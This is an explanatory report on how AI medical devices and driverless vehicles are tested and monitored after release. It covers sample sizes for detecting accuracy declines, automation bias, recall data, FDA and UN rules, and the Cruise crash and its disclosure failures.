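The news site STAT reported that in 2022 Epic changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to tune the model on their own patients before using it. The Michigan results therefore don't apply to the current version. But the advice to tune the model locally means that a hospital can't simply rely on accuracy measured elsewhere.

A model can also perform well when tested alone but badly when a person uses it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford, reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever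 they would normally use at home, which was often a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Participants who used language models did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming the condition. They often left out important symptoms. The models frequently mentioned a relevant condition, but users didn't always pick it out from the other suggestions. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

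All three models date from 2024, and today's are much more capable. A newer model's questions may be better at drawing out the missing symptoms. But the models in this study already had the knowledge to answer correctly about 95 percent of the time, so more medical knowledge alone would have helped little. A maker has to test its current product with ordinary people to find out whether it does better.

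The researchers also tried replacing the human participants with simulated patients played by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the human participants and were a poor guide to how people would do. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore be far too confident in it at release.

Current models are also inconsistent. Kelly and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy and that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, their average fell to 86 percent. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks show how well a model can do, but not how badly.

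Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. The results suggest that testers should ask a generative AI device the same question several times in different words. They don't give an error rate for software that reads scans, because the questions weren't medical.

Even a perfect score would prove little about rare errors. By the formula, 544 correct answers in a row show only that a model is wrong at most about once in 180 questions. A chatbot with an error rate at that limit and a million users a day could give more than 5,000 wrong answers daily.

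### What simulation, silent trials and pilots add

Simulation lets a developer test dangerous situations without hurting anyone, and repeat rare ones thousands of times. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that also estimates a crash rate by placing a car in realistic traffic. In about 6,000 runs, the planning part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. A gap that large is useful evidence even if the simulator is far from exact.

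A good result would be harder to interpret. The researchers gave Autoware perfect information about nearby objects and traffic lights, so they couldn't have discovered a camera that misses pedestrians at dusk. Waymo has reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. That test covers mistakes people make, but a machine may make different ones. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95 percent of automated vehicles' accidents and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for humans. Tests built around situations that humans find hard could miss most of these.

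In medicine, a silent trial (the shadow deployment described earlier) tests a model on real cases instead of simulated ones. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues describe one at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children in *The Silent Trial* (2022). Their model predicted which babies with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was about 0.90 on past cases but fell to about 0.50 on new ones. The team traced the problem partly to differences between the old and new patients, and could correct it before any child's treatment depended on the model.

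Silent trials cost little relative to what they reveal, and a hospital can use one to learn whether a model suits its own patients. But a hospital with 100 suitable cases a day would need ten months to collect the 30,000 in the earlier example, and it would have to determine the correct answer for each one. The trial also cannot show how doctors would respond to the software's alarms.

A supervised pilot can show that, since people act on the output. It is also the first chance to see whether doctors ignore too many alarms or trust the software too much. As the earlier calculation showed, a small pilot catches frequent harms but misses rare ones. If the supervising doctors correct most of the software's mistakes, the number of injured patients indicates how safe the doctors and software are together, and the software alone could be much less safe.

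Sometimes the supervisor causes the failure. In Atlanta in January 2026, a safety driver for the shuttle company May Mobility fell asleep with his hand on the steering wheel. This kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

Some failures appear only after wide use. A journalist reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked, ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Stopping after a collision is usually right, and few test designers would have thought of this exception.

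The hardest failures to find in advance are those that affect many vehicles at once. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos froze and blocked major intersections. The formula treats each trip as a separate trial, but that evening hundreds of trips could fail for the same reason. Millions more miles on days with working traffic lights would have revealed little about this problem. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever methods developers used. They recommended pilots, followed by scheduled safety reviews at which regulators could change the requirements.

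## Whether monitoring in medicine catches harm in time

The scheduled safety reviews that Kalra and Paddock recommended would need data from ordinary use. In medicine, someone first has to choose a measure of the software's performance and find out what was really wrong with each patient. They then compare the results with a threshold, look for the cause of any decline, and repair the software or stop using it. Each step takes time, and the software can keep harming patients until the last one is finished.

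### Choosing a measure and learning the right answer

Patients care most about whether they live longer or suffer less, but these outcomes are harder to track than the software's accuracy, because deaths and complications take a long time to appear and depend on many other things. Lunde found that few cleared devices have studies of such outcomes, so most have no baseline for measuring a decline.

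Some measures of accuracy reveal a problem sooner than others, as researchers from the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA explain in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023). They note that AUC is easy to interpret but slow to reveal a decline. Checking accuracy within particular groups of patients is more sensitive, but a hospital needs enough data to set a threshold for each group. The strictest check they consider is whether the model's risk estimates are too extreme for any group. This check may detect a problem soonest, but the problem could affect only a handful of patients or be a flaw the model had from the start.

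All these measures depend on the true diagnosis or outcome, which is often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). Incomplete records can also make software look better than it is. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 women, 50 of them have breast cancer, and the software flags 40 of the 50. If doctors take biopsies only from women the software flagged, the records will show only those 40 cancers, and the software's sensitivity will appear to be 100 percent instead of 80 percent. Doctors will find the other ten cancers only when the women develop symptoms or return for their next screening.

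The same paper proposes checking first for changes in the incoming data, which a hospital can do without waiting for diagnoses. If a hospital buys a new scanner, a statistical test could show within days that its images differ from the earlier ones, but the software may read the new images as well as it read the old ones.

Accuracy can also fall while the incoming data stay the same. In 2016, international guidelines redefined sepsis in terms of organ failure instead of general signs of inflammation. Models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one, according to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*. A check of incoming data would have missed this problem because the patients hadn't changed.

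### How long a decline takes to show

Suppose breast-screening software normally catches 90 percent of cancers, and a hospital wants to know if that share has fallen to 80 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. If *p*₀ is the normal sensitivity and *p*₁ the reduced one, the number of confirmed cancers it needs is approximately

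*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]².

The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the 0.842 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.8, the expression in square brackets is 8.30, and its square is about 69. Software working normally would miss about seven of 69 cancers, while the worse version would miss about 14, so the hospital would set its alarm at 11 or 12 missed cancers.

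If 0.5 percent of the women screened have cancer, the hospital needs 69 / 0.005 = 13,800 scans to collect 69 cases. The table shows how the requirement changes with the size of the fall.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cancers needed | Scans needed | Time at 20,000 scans a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 4,000 | 10 weeks |
| 80% | 69 | 13,800 | 8 months |
| 85% | 253 | 50,600 | 2.5 years |

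These times don't include the wait for missed cancers to surface. Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial followed women for two years to find them. If this hospital did the same, it would need about two years and eight months to confirm a fall in sensitivity to 80 percent. By then the software would have missed about 27 more cancers than at its normal sensitivity. A radiologist who also read every scan would catch some of them and might reveal the problem sooner. If the software alone decided which scans were normal, the hospital might notice nothing until the cancers surfaced.

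A hospital can get an earlier warning by tracking the share of scans the software flags. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 5 to 4 percent would take about 2,740 scans, or seven weeks. However, the share might also fall because fewer women have suspicious scans, so the hospital would still have to investigate.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A hospital that tests ten models every quarter does 40 tests a year. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it should expect two false alarms a year and has an 87 percent chance of at least one. Lowering the rate to 1 percent would raise the number of scans needed in the main example from 13,800 to 21,600. Regulators haven't settled where to set such limits. In 2025 the FDA was still asking what should trigger a closer evaluation, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*.

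Fifty hospitals of this size that pooled their data would collect 13,800 scans in about five days, although they would still have to wait for the missed cancers to be discovered. Pooling works well when a faulty update affects every hospital, but it can hide a local problem. If sensitivity fell from 90 to 60 percent at just one of the 50, the combined figure would drop by only 0.6 percentage points. A national monitoring system therefore needs to examine each hospital's results as well as the total.

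### When a useful alert makes a model look wrong

Some software predicts events that doctors then try to prevent. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 50 would return without extra help. Their doctors book early follow-up appointments, which prevent 20 of those returns. The hospital's records show that only 30 of the 100 patients came back, so the model seems to have become less accurate even though its predictions were right and its alerts helped.

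*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem with predictions of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to a warning with fluids and steroids and the patient's blood pressure does not drop, the warning looks like a false alarm. A hospital that judged the model by these records might switch it off even though it was protecting patients. A company that retrained the model on them could do more damage, because the new version might learn that patients with these signs are safe and stop flagging them.

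The distortion can also make a model's reassuring predictions seem more reliable than they are if a hospital checks them only in patients who received standard care. Doctors tend to give extra care to the patients who seem at highest risk, so those left with standard care are healthier than average.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) proposes a partial remedy. The hospital would look only at patients who received standard care, and compare predicted with actual risk among those with similar characteristics. This can work if the records include whatever led doctors to treat some patients differently. But if a doctor booked a follow-up because a patient looked frail, and nobody recorded the frailty, the comparison could mislead.

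Feng and colleagues also consider randomly assigning patients to extra or standard care, so that doctors' choices don't affect the comparison. That may be acceptable when the extra care is a follow-up appointment of uncertain value, but withholding urgent treatment from patients with suspected sepsis would be much harder to justify.

Image-reading software mostly avoids this problem because a biopsy doesn't change whether a tumour was there when the patient had the scan. Its main difficulty is that doctors may never look for the tumours it missed.

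### Finding the cause and repairing the software

An alarm shows that a model's performance has changed but usually not why. The hospital and the maker often have to investigate together, because the hospital usually can't inspect the model and the maker may not know about changes in the hospital's patients or equipment, such as new scanner settings.

If fixing the problem means changing the model, the maker generally has to file a new submission with the FDA, unless a predetermined change control plan already covers the change. The FDA reviews such a plan along with the application for the device, according to its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

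Suppose a company has tested its mammography software on two brands of scanner and expects hospitals to buy a third. Its plan might commit it to retraining the model on 5,000 images from the new brand and testing it on a separate set. The company could release the update only if the model caught at least 88 percent of cancers on the new scanner and did no worse on the old ones, but it wouldn't need to file another application. The plan wouldn't cover extending the software to predict a woman's risk of cancer in five years' time.

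Few makers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025 and found plans for 43, or 5.4 percent. Public documents for 72 percent of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the method for making them, an assessment of their impact and a way to notify users.

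Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 70 percent of notification plans used changes to the label or instructions, and only 30 percent used direct correspondence. Staff who don't reread the instructions could easily miss an update, even though a recent update is one of the first things to check when accuracy falls.

Dabek's team called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and said the barriers had not yet been identified. The low uptake doesn't show that makers are leaving faults unrepaired, since some products may not need significant changes. Frequent updates would also make monitoring harder. If the hospital in the example received a new version every quarter, it would see only about 25 cancers per version, far fewer than the 69 it needs. Koopman's objection about resetting Waymo's odometer applies here too.

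### What recalls and incident reports show

Recalls show how often the monitoring process ends in action. In the United States, a recall can mean correcting a device as well as removing it, so many software recalls are repairs. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed a similar group of devices until August 2024.

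| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices examined | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Time to recall | 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days after authorisation |
| Link with clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation | 7.8% recalled without a clinical performance study, 2.6% with one |

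Lee's team counted 182 recalls in all, because some devices had several. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of them. The share that came within a year of clearance was about double the figure for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Premarket evaluation may have missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed. The early recalls are also a sign that monitoring sometimes works fairly quickly. Repairs were slower. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

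Low recall rates are hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that makers had recalled 5.8 percent of AI devices, a lower rate than for other devices cleared through the 510(k) route. AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to notice than a pump stopping, because a program that misses a tumour appears to be working normally.

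The link between missing clinical evidence and recalls is also uncertain. Ren's team found that makers recalled 12.1 percent of products that combined software with hardware but only 2.1 percent of standalone software, so some recalls may have had little to do with AI. After adjusting for such differences, they estimated that missing information about clinical studies was associated with a 39 percent higher risk of recall, but the plausible range ran from 16 percent lower to about 3.5 times as high. Problems with how people used a device were more strongly associated with recall, though that estimate was uncertain too.

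Ren's team also looked for warnings in the FDA's database of adverse events and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, so anyone watching only these sources would have missed about half of them. Somebody probably discovered those faults in another way, such as through the company's own tests or a direct complaint.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) show in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that the FDA's database reveals little about most AI devices because it holds almost no reports on them. They linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose monitor accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63 percent. The paper attributes more than 98 percent of the reports to fewer than five devices, but its table gives about 82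 percent for the four largest product types.

The reports often lacked basic facts. All omitted the location of the event, 73 percent omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32 percent omitted the date. Investigators need such details to tell whether a model is failing at one hospital or many. The database recorded two deaths, but neither report gave any reason to blame the device.

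Babic's team thinks the form is part of the problem, because the FDA designed it for physical devices. Companies must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. A model that works as designed but has become less accurate for older patients doesn't fit easily into these categories, and no single missed diagnosis would reveal the pattern. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Better forms would help investigators, but finding a small rise in errors requires systematic measurement.

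### What hospitals check for themselves

Much of that measurement would have to happen in hospitals. A US government-funded survey, reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), found that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records in 2024. The table shows how many of those hospitals checked it.

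| Type of check | Did it for all or most models | Did it for some or few | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The share of hospitals checking all or most of their models for accuracy had risen from 63 percent a year earlier, and the share checking for bias had risen from 44 percent. But the survey covered only whether hospitals did these checks, not how well they did them. A hospital that compared 50 alarms with patients' records could truthfully report that it had evaluated a model, although the earlier calculation shows that such a small sample reveals little. Only 51 percent of the hospitals approached in 2024 replied. Nearly a fifth didn't know whether anyone monitored the models after launch, which is worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about the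 hospital's information technology.

Smaller and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI, and less likely to evaluate it for accuracy and bias when they did. They have fewer patients, which makes a decline in a model's performance harder to detect, and fewer staff to look for one. A model could therefore go wrong for longest in the hospitals least like the large ones that usually test it.

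Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32 percent in 2024. Most of them used it to draft notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and 34 percent of hospitals used AI to write discharge summaries for patients. These summaries are harder to monitor than yes-or-no predictions because someone has to check each one against the patient's record for missing drugs or invented diagnoses.

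The FDA is paying for research into whether AI could do some of this reading. It has awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a "jury" of language models that would evaluate AI-written radiology reports across a million examinations, according to *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026). If the jury works, hospitals could check every report instead of a small sample. But models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, like the programming teams that Butler and Finelli described, so radiologists would still have to check a random sample of the reports the jury approved.

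### Whether a human reviewer is enough

Many hospitals rely on a doctor to catch the software's mistakes as they happen. Slow monitoring would matter much less if doctors did this reliably, but they can miss mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it conflicts with other evidence.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

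| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They knew they were in an experiment and that no patient's health depended on their answers. In practice they might be more careful, but they would also be busier, and the software's errors would be much rarer and therefore easier to overlook.

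Showing doctors the software's reasoning may not help them catch its errors. Jabbour and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems. A deliberately biased model lowered their diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the difference could have been due to chance. The US exemption for decision support software may therefore assume more checking than busy clinicians do.

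Human review can still improve care overall. In the MASAI trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms. But a team can do better on average than doctors alone and still catch few of the software's errors, so a hospital has to measure both the team's overall results and how often it catches those errors.

Automation bias also affects monitoring. If a hospital treats the reviewing doctor's final diagnosis as the correct answer, and the doctor tends to follow the software, the two will agree even when both are wrong. The hospital could avoid this by having a second doctor read a random sample of scans without seeing the software's output.

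Marcus Schabacker of ECRI has questioned how much human review protects patients when it is a formality, Health Data Management reports. A hospital can require a doctor to look at every X-ray, but the doctor may only glance at it, and the hospital may still not know how often reviewers catch serious mistakes. Airports test their baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Hospitals could similarly test doctors by mixing in old scans with known diagnoses and wrong software suggestions, as long as nobody could mistake them for current patients' scans.

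Doctors may also lose skills they no longer practise. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

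The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between them. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But even with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, which was below the original rate. The later patients may therefore have had fewer adenomas to find, in which case loss of skill would explain only part of the fall. Each period lasted only about three months, and the study couldn't show whether the doctors' detection rate would recover with practice.

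Even so, a possible loss of this size matters for anyone planning to suspend a faulty system, because a hospital that switches off its software may not get back the quality of care it had before adopting it. The hospital could reduce this risk by having doctors do some procedures without AI each month, which would also show how well they perform on their own.

### Who pays and who can switch a device off

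The most substantial American attempt to fill these gaps is only beginning. On 18 November 2026, Schabacker announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), the project will set up an advisory group of hospitals, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards.

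Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027. If the 12 months start only then, a full year's results can't arrive before spring 2028. If mostly well-equipped hospitals join, the results will be of little use for judging small ones, which is also a weakness of the British plan for early deployments. ECRI (2026) announced in August that it had also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and reports have begun to arrive. These may provide individual warnings sooner, but voluntary reports, like those in the FDA's database, cover only the failures people notice.

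Taxpayers cover some of the cost of monitoring through a federal contract, but somebody still has to pay for the work in each hospital. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations, told the FDA that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technology for it. The association wants closer monitoring for high-risk devices and less for the rest, according to the trade magazine 24x7. It also suggested that makers submit detailed monitoring plans when they apply for clearance, and that federal agencies work together on training and possible funding.

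The association has an interest in keeping its members' costs down, but concentrating on high-risk devices makes sense because so few hospitals could confirm a modest decline on their own. The maker should probably pay for most of the analysis, since it earns money from every hospital and can spread the cost among them. Hospitals would still have to supply the diagnoses. Hugh Harvey, a British doctor who writes about medical AI, warns in *Sharp focus* (2026) that a decline can go unnoticed for months, and that monitoring duties will benefit patients only if somebody enforces and funds them.

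Stopping a device takes far fewer resources than monitoring it, but staff have to know who is allowed to do it. Health Data Management separates three decisions: overriding the software for one patient, suspending it across a department, and judging that it is safe to use again. In the 2024 hospital survey, 74 percent of hospitals using predictive AI said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating it, and about a quarter named four. Several reviewers may notice more problems, but each may wait for another to act.

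If a radiologist sees the software miss two obvious fractures on a Saturday night, she shouldn't have to wait for a monthly committee meeting to have it suspended. The hospital could let the senior doctor on duty suspend the software at once, and require the committee's approval to turn it back on. A mistaken suspension might then only slow work for a few days, as long as the department still has enough staff who can read the scans without the software.

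## Whether monitoring in transport catches harm in time

A system is easier to switch off on the roads than in a hospital. If a city loses its robotaxis for a week, most passengers can take a bus or an ordinary taxi. Harm is also easier to recognise, because a crash is usually obvious at once, while a missed tumour may stay hidden for two years. But serious crashes are rare, and the company under investigation usually owns the cameras and sensors that recorded them.

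### What the UN rules require

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. The rules require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

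The maker must run an audited safety management system from development to the end of a vehicle's life. It must test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulator is realistic enough to rely on. It then submits a safety case. Once the vehicle is in use, the maker must monitor it, report problems to the authorities and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each vehicle must also store safety data that the authorities can retrieve in a standard format.

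Monitoring is supposed to keep the safety case up to date. Suppose a maker claims that its car will stop for people on unlit roads, and supports the claim with track tests in which the car detected dummies 80 metres away. If reports from real streets show the car detecting people in dark clothing only at 30 metres, the evidence no longer supports the claim. The maker then has to improve the car or keep it off unlit roads.

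The rules rely on this process more than on strict pass/fail tests, as Japan's delegate told the forum in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. This makes it harder to tell whether a particular car complies.

The human-driver standard sets no numerical threshold. Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, complained that it "lacks objective measurement criteria". Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products and usually wants stricter rules than carmakers do, also asked how regulators would measure equivalence. The guidance since proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose their own method and explain it. Two manufacturers could then meet the same standard with evidence that isn't comparable.

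### What companies must report, and when

Consumer Reports describes three layers of reporting in the UN rules. A maker must promptly notify the authority of a "critical" occurrence, send a short-term report on both critical and "significant" occurrences, and report periodically on wider trends.

The thresholds include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a vehicle to be towed. The Alliance thinks these are too broad, because someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as having had medical attention, and a minor knock to a sensor could make an automated car undrivable. It would prefer the thresholds in the US crash-reporting order, which its members already follow.

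However, the UN list also covers failures to meet the rules' driving requirements, which include obeying traffic law. A car that drove into a closed lane and hit nothing would therefore probably be reportable. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* records a proposal, made during work on the guidance, to remove "collision" as an example of such a failure because some collisions are not the automated car's fault. The reports may therefore include crashes that reveal no software fault, as well as serious faults that caused no crash.

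### Two agreements with different legal force

The forum adopted nearly the same technical requirements under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It isn't in force yet. The UN notified governments of the text on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), and it becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The earliest date is therefore late January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules were expected to take effect within about a month. A government can also decline to apply the regulation.

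Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that the United States and China have joined. Twelve parties, including both countries and the EU, voted for it on 24 June 2026, and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation has no direct effect on companies. Each government that signed up is expected to start its own process to adopt some or all of the text, but may decline if it explains why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

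China says its national rule builds on the draft and adds more detail. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the draft into federal regulations. American law requires safety standards to be objective and measurable, and a safety case is neither. The Alliance adds that reviewing safety cases before deployment would amount to type approval, which NHTSA cannot legally require, and that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess them in the depth the rules call for. NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance instead. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and driving through work zones among the guidance's possible chapters, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

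### Permits, crash reports and Britain's new law

California comes closest to staged authorisation. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. The DMV can suspend a permit or restrict where and when a company's cars drive.

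The federal government has no such graduated system. Its main source of information is NHTSA's 2021 *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving driverless systems or advanced driver assistance. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. A revision in June 2025 gave them five days and ended the requirement to report some minor crashes.

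In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) asked for a three-year extension of the government approval it needs to collect these reports. In a later notice it asked for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had since lapsed. A lapse could matter because US law generally protects companies from penalties for ignoring a federal information request that lacks current approval.

The order has two larger gaps. First, a company has to report a crash only once it knows about it. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from social media two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators called a month later, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars to have a duty to find such crashes. Second, companies don't have to report how many miles their systems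 drive. Consumer Reports wants them to, so that others can calculate crash rates.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving vehicles need permission before use and are monitored afterwards. They must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on this standard and two others, including a lower one that required vehicles to be safer than the average driver.

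Under the Act, a company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. The government can fine that company, order it to fix a problem, or vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents to find out what went wrong without assigning blame. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. Most of this is still untested because the government planned to put the full system into effect only in the second half of 2027.

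| | Permission before driverless use | Main information after release | How an authority can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | Type approval based on audit, tests and safety case | Critical and significant occurrences, and trends | National approval authority acts against the approval |
| California | A permit for each stage | Collision reports and requests to the company | Restrict or suspend a permit |
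| US federal government | None specific to driverless software | Reports of certain crashes | Investigate defects and oversee recalls |
| UK Act (not yet fully in force) | Authorisation, plus an operator's licence if nobody in the car is responsible for it | Reports and data the government requires | Fine, order a fix, restrict, suspend or withdraw |

### Cruise in 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The taxi drove forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

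By the time Cruise employees met regulators the next day, more than 100 people at the company knew about the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct found that employees had tried to play the full video in three meetings. Poor internet connections probably stopped officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what it showed. The DMV said it heard about the dragging from another government agency and then had to ask for the full video.

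| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 October 2023 | The crash |
| 3 October | Cruise meets regulators and files a federal crash report that omits the dragging |
| 13 October | The DMV receives the full video, by its own account; Cruise's follow-up federal report is due and also omits the dragging |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits |
| 26 October | Cruise stops driverless operations across the country |
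| November | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change the software; its chief executive resigns |
| June 2024 | The Public Utilities Commission approves a $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits filing a false report to influence the federal investigation and agrees to a $500,000 fine |
| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business |

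The DMV acted 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it says it received the full video. Cruise cars with the same fault kept carrying passengers during those three weeks. If Cruise had explained the dragging on the first morning, the DMV could have considered a suspension almost three weeks earlier.

The law firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but didn't conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors more than the firm had found. Whether employees hid the fact or failed to mention it matters less for the design of a monitoring system than it might seem, because regulators went without it for just as long either way.

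The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, and it never again carried the public without a driver. A company deciding how much to disclose would therefore worry mostly about its permits. That worry encourages it to be honest if it expects to be caught, but otherwise to say little. Britain's criminal offence would add a personal risk for managers, which might change how much the company discloses.

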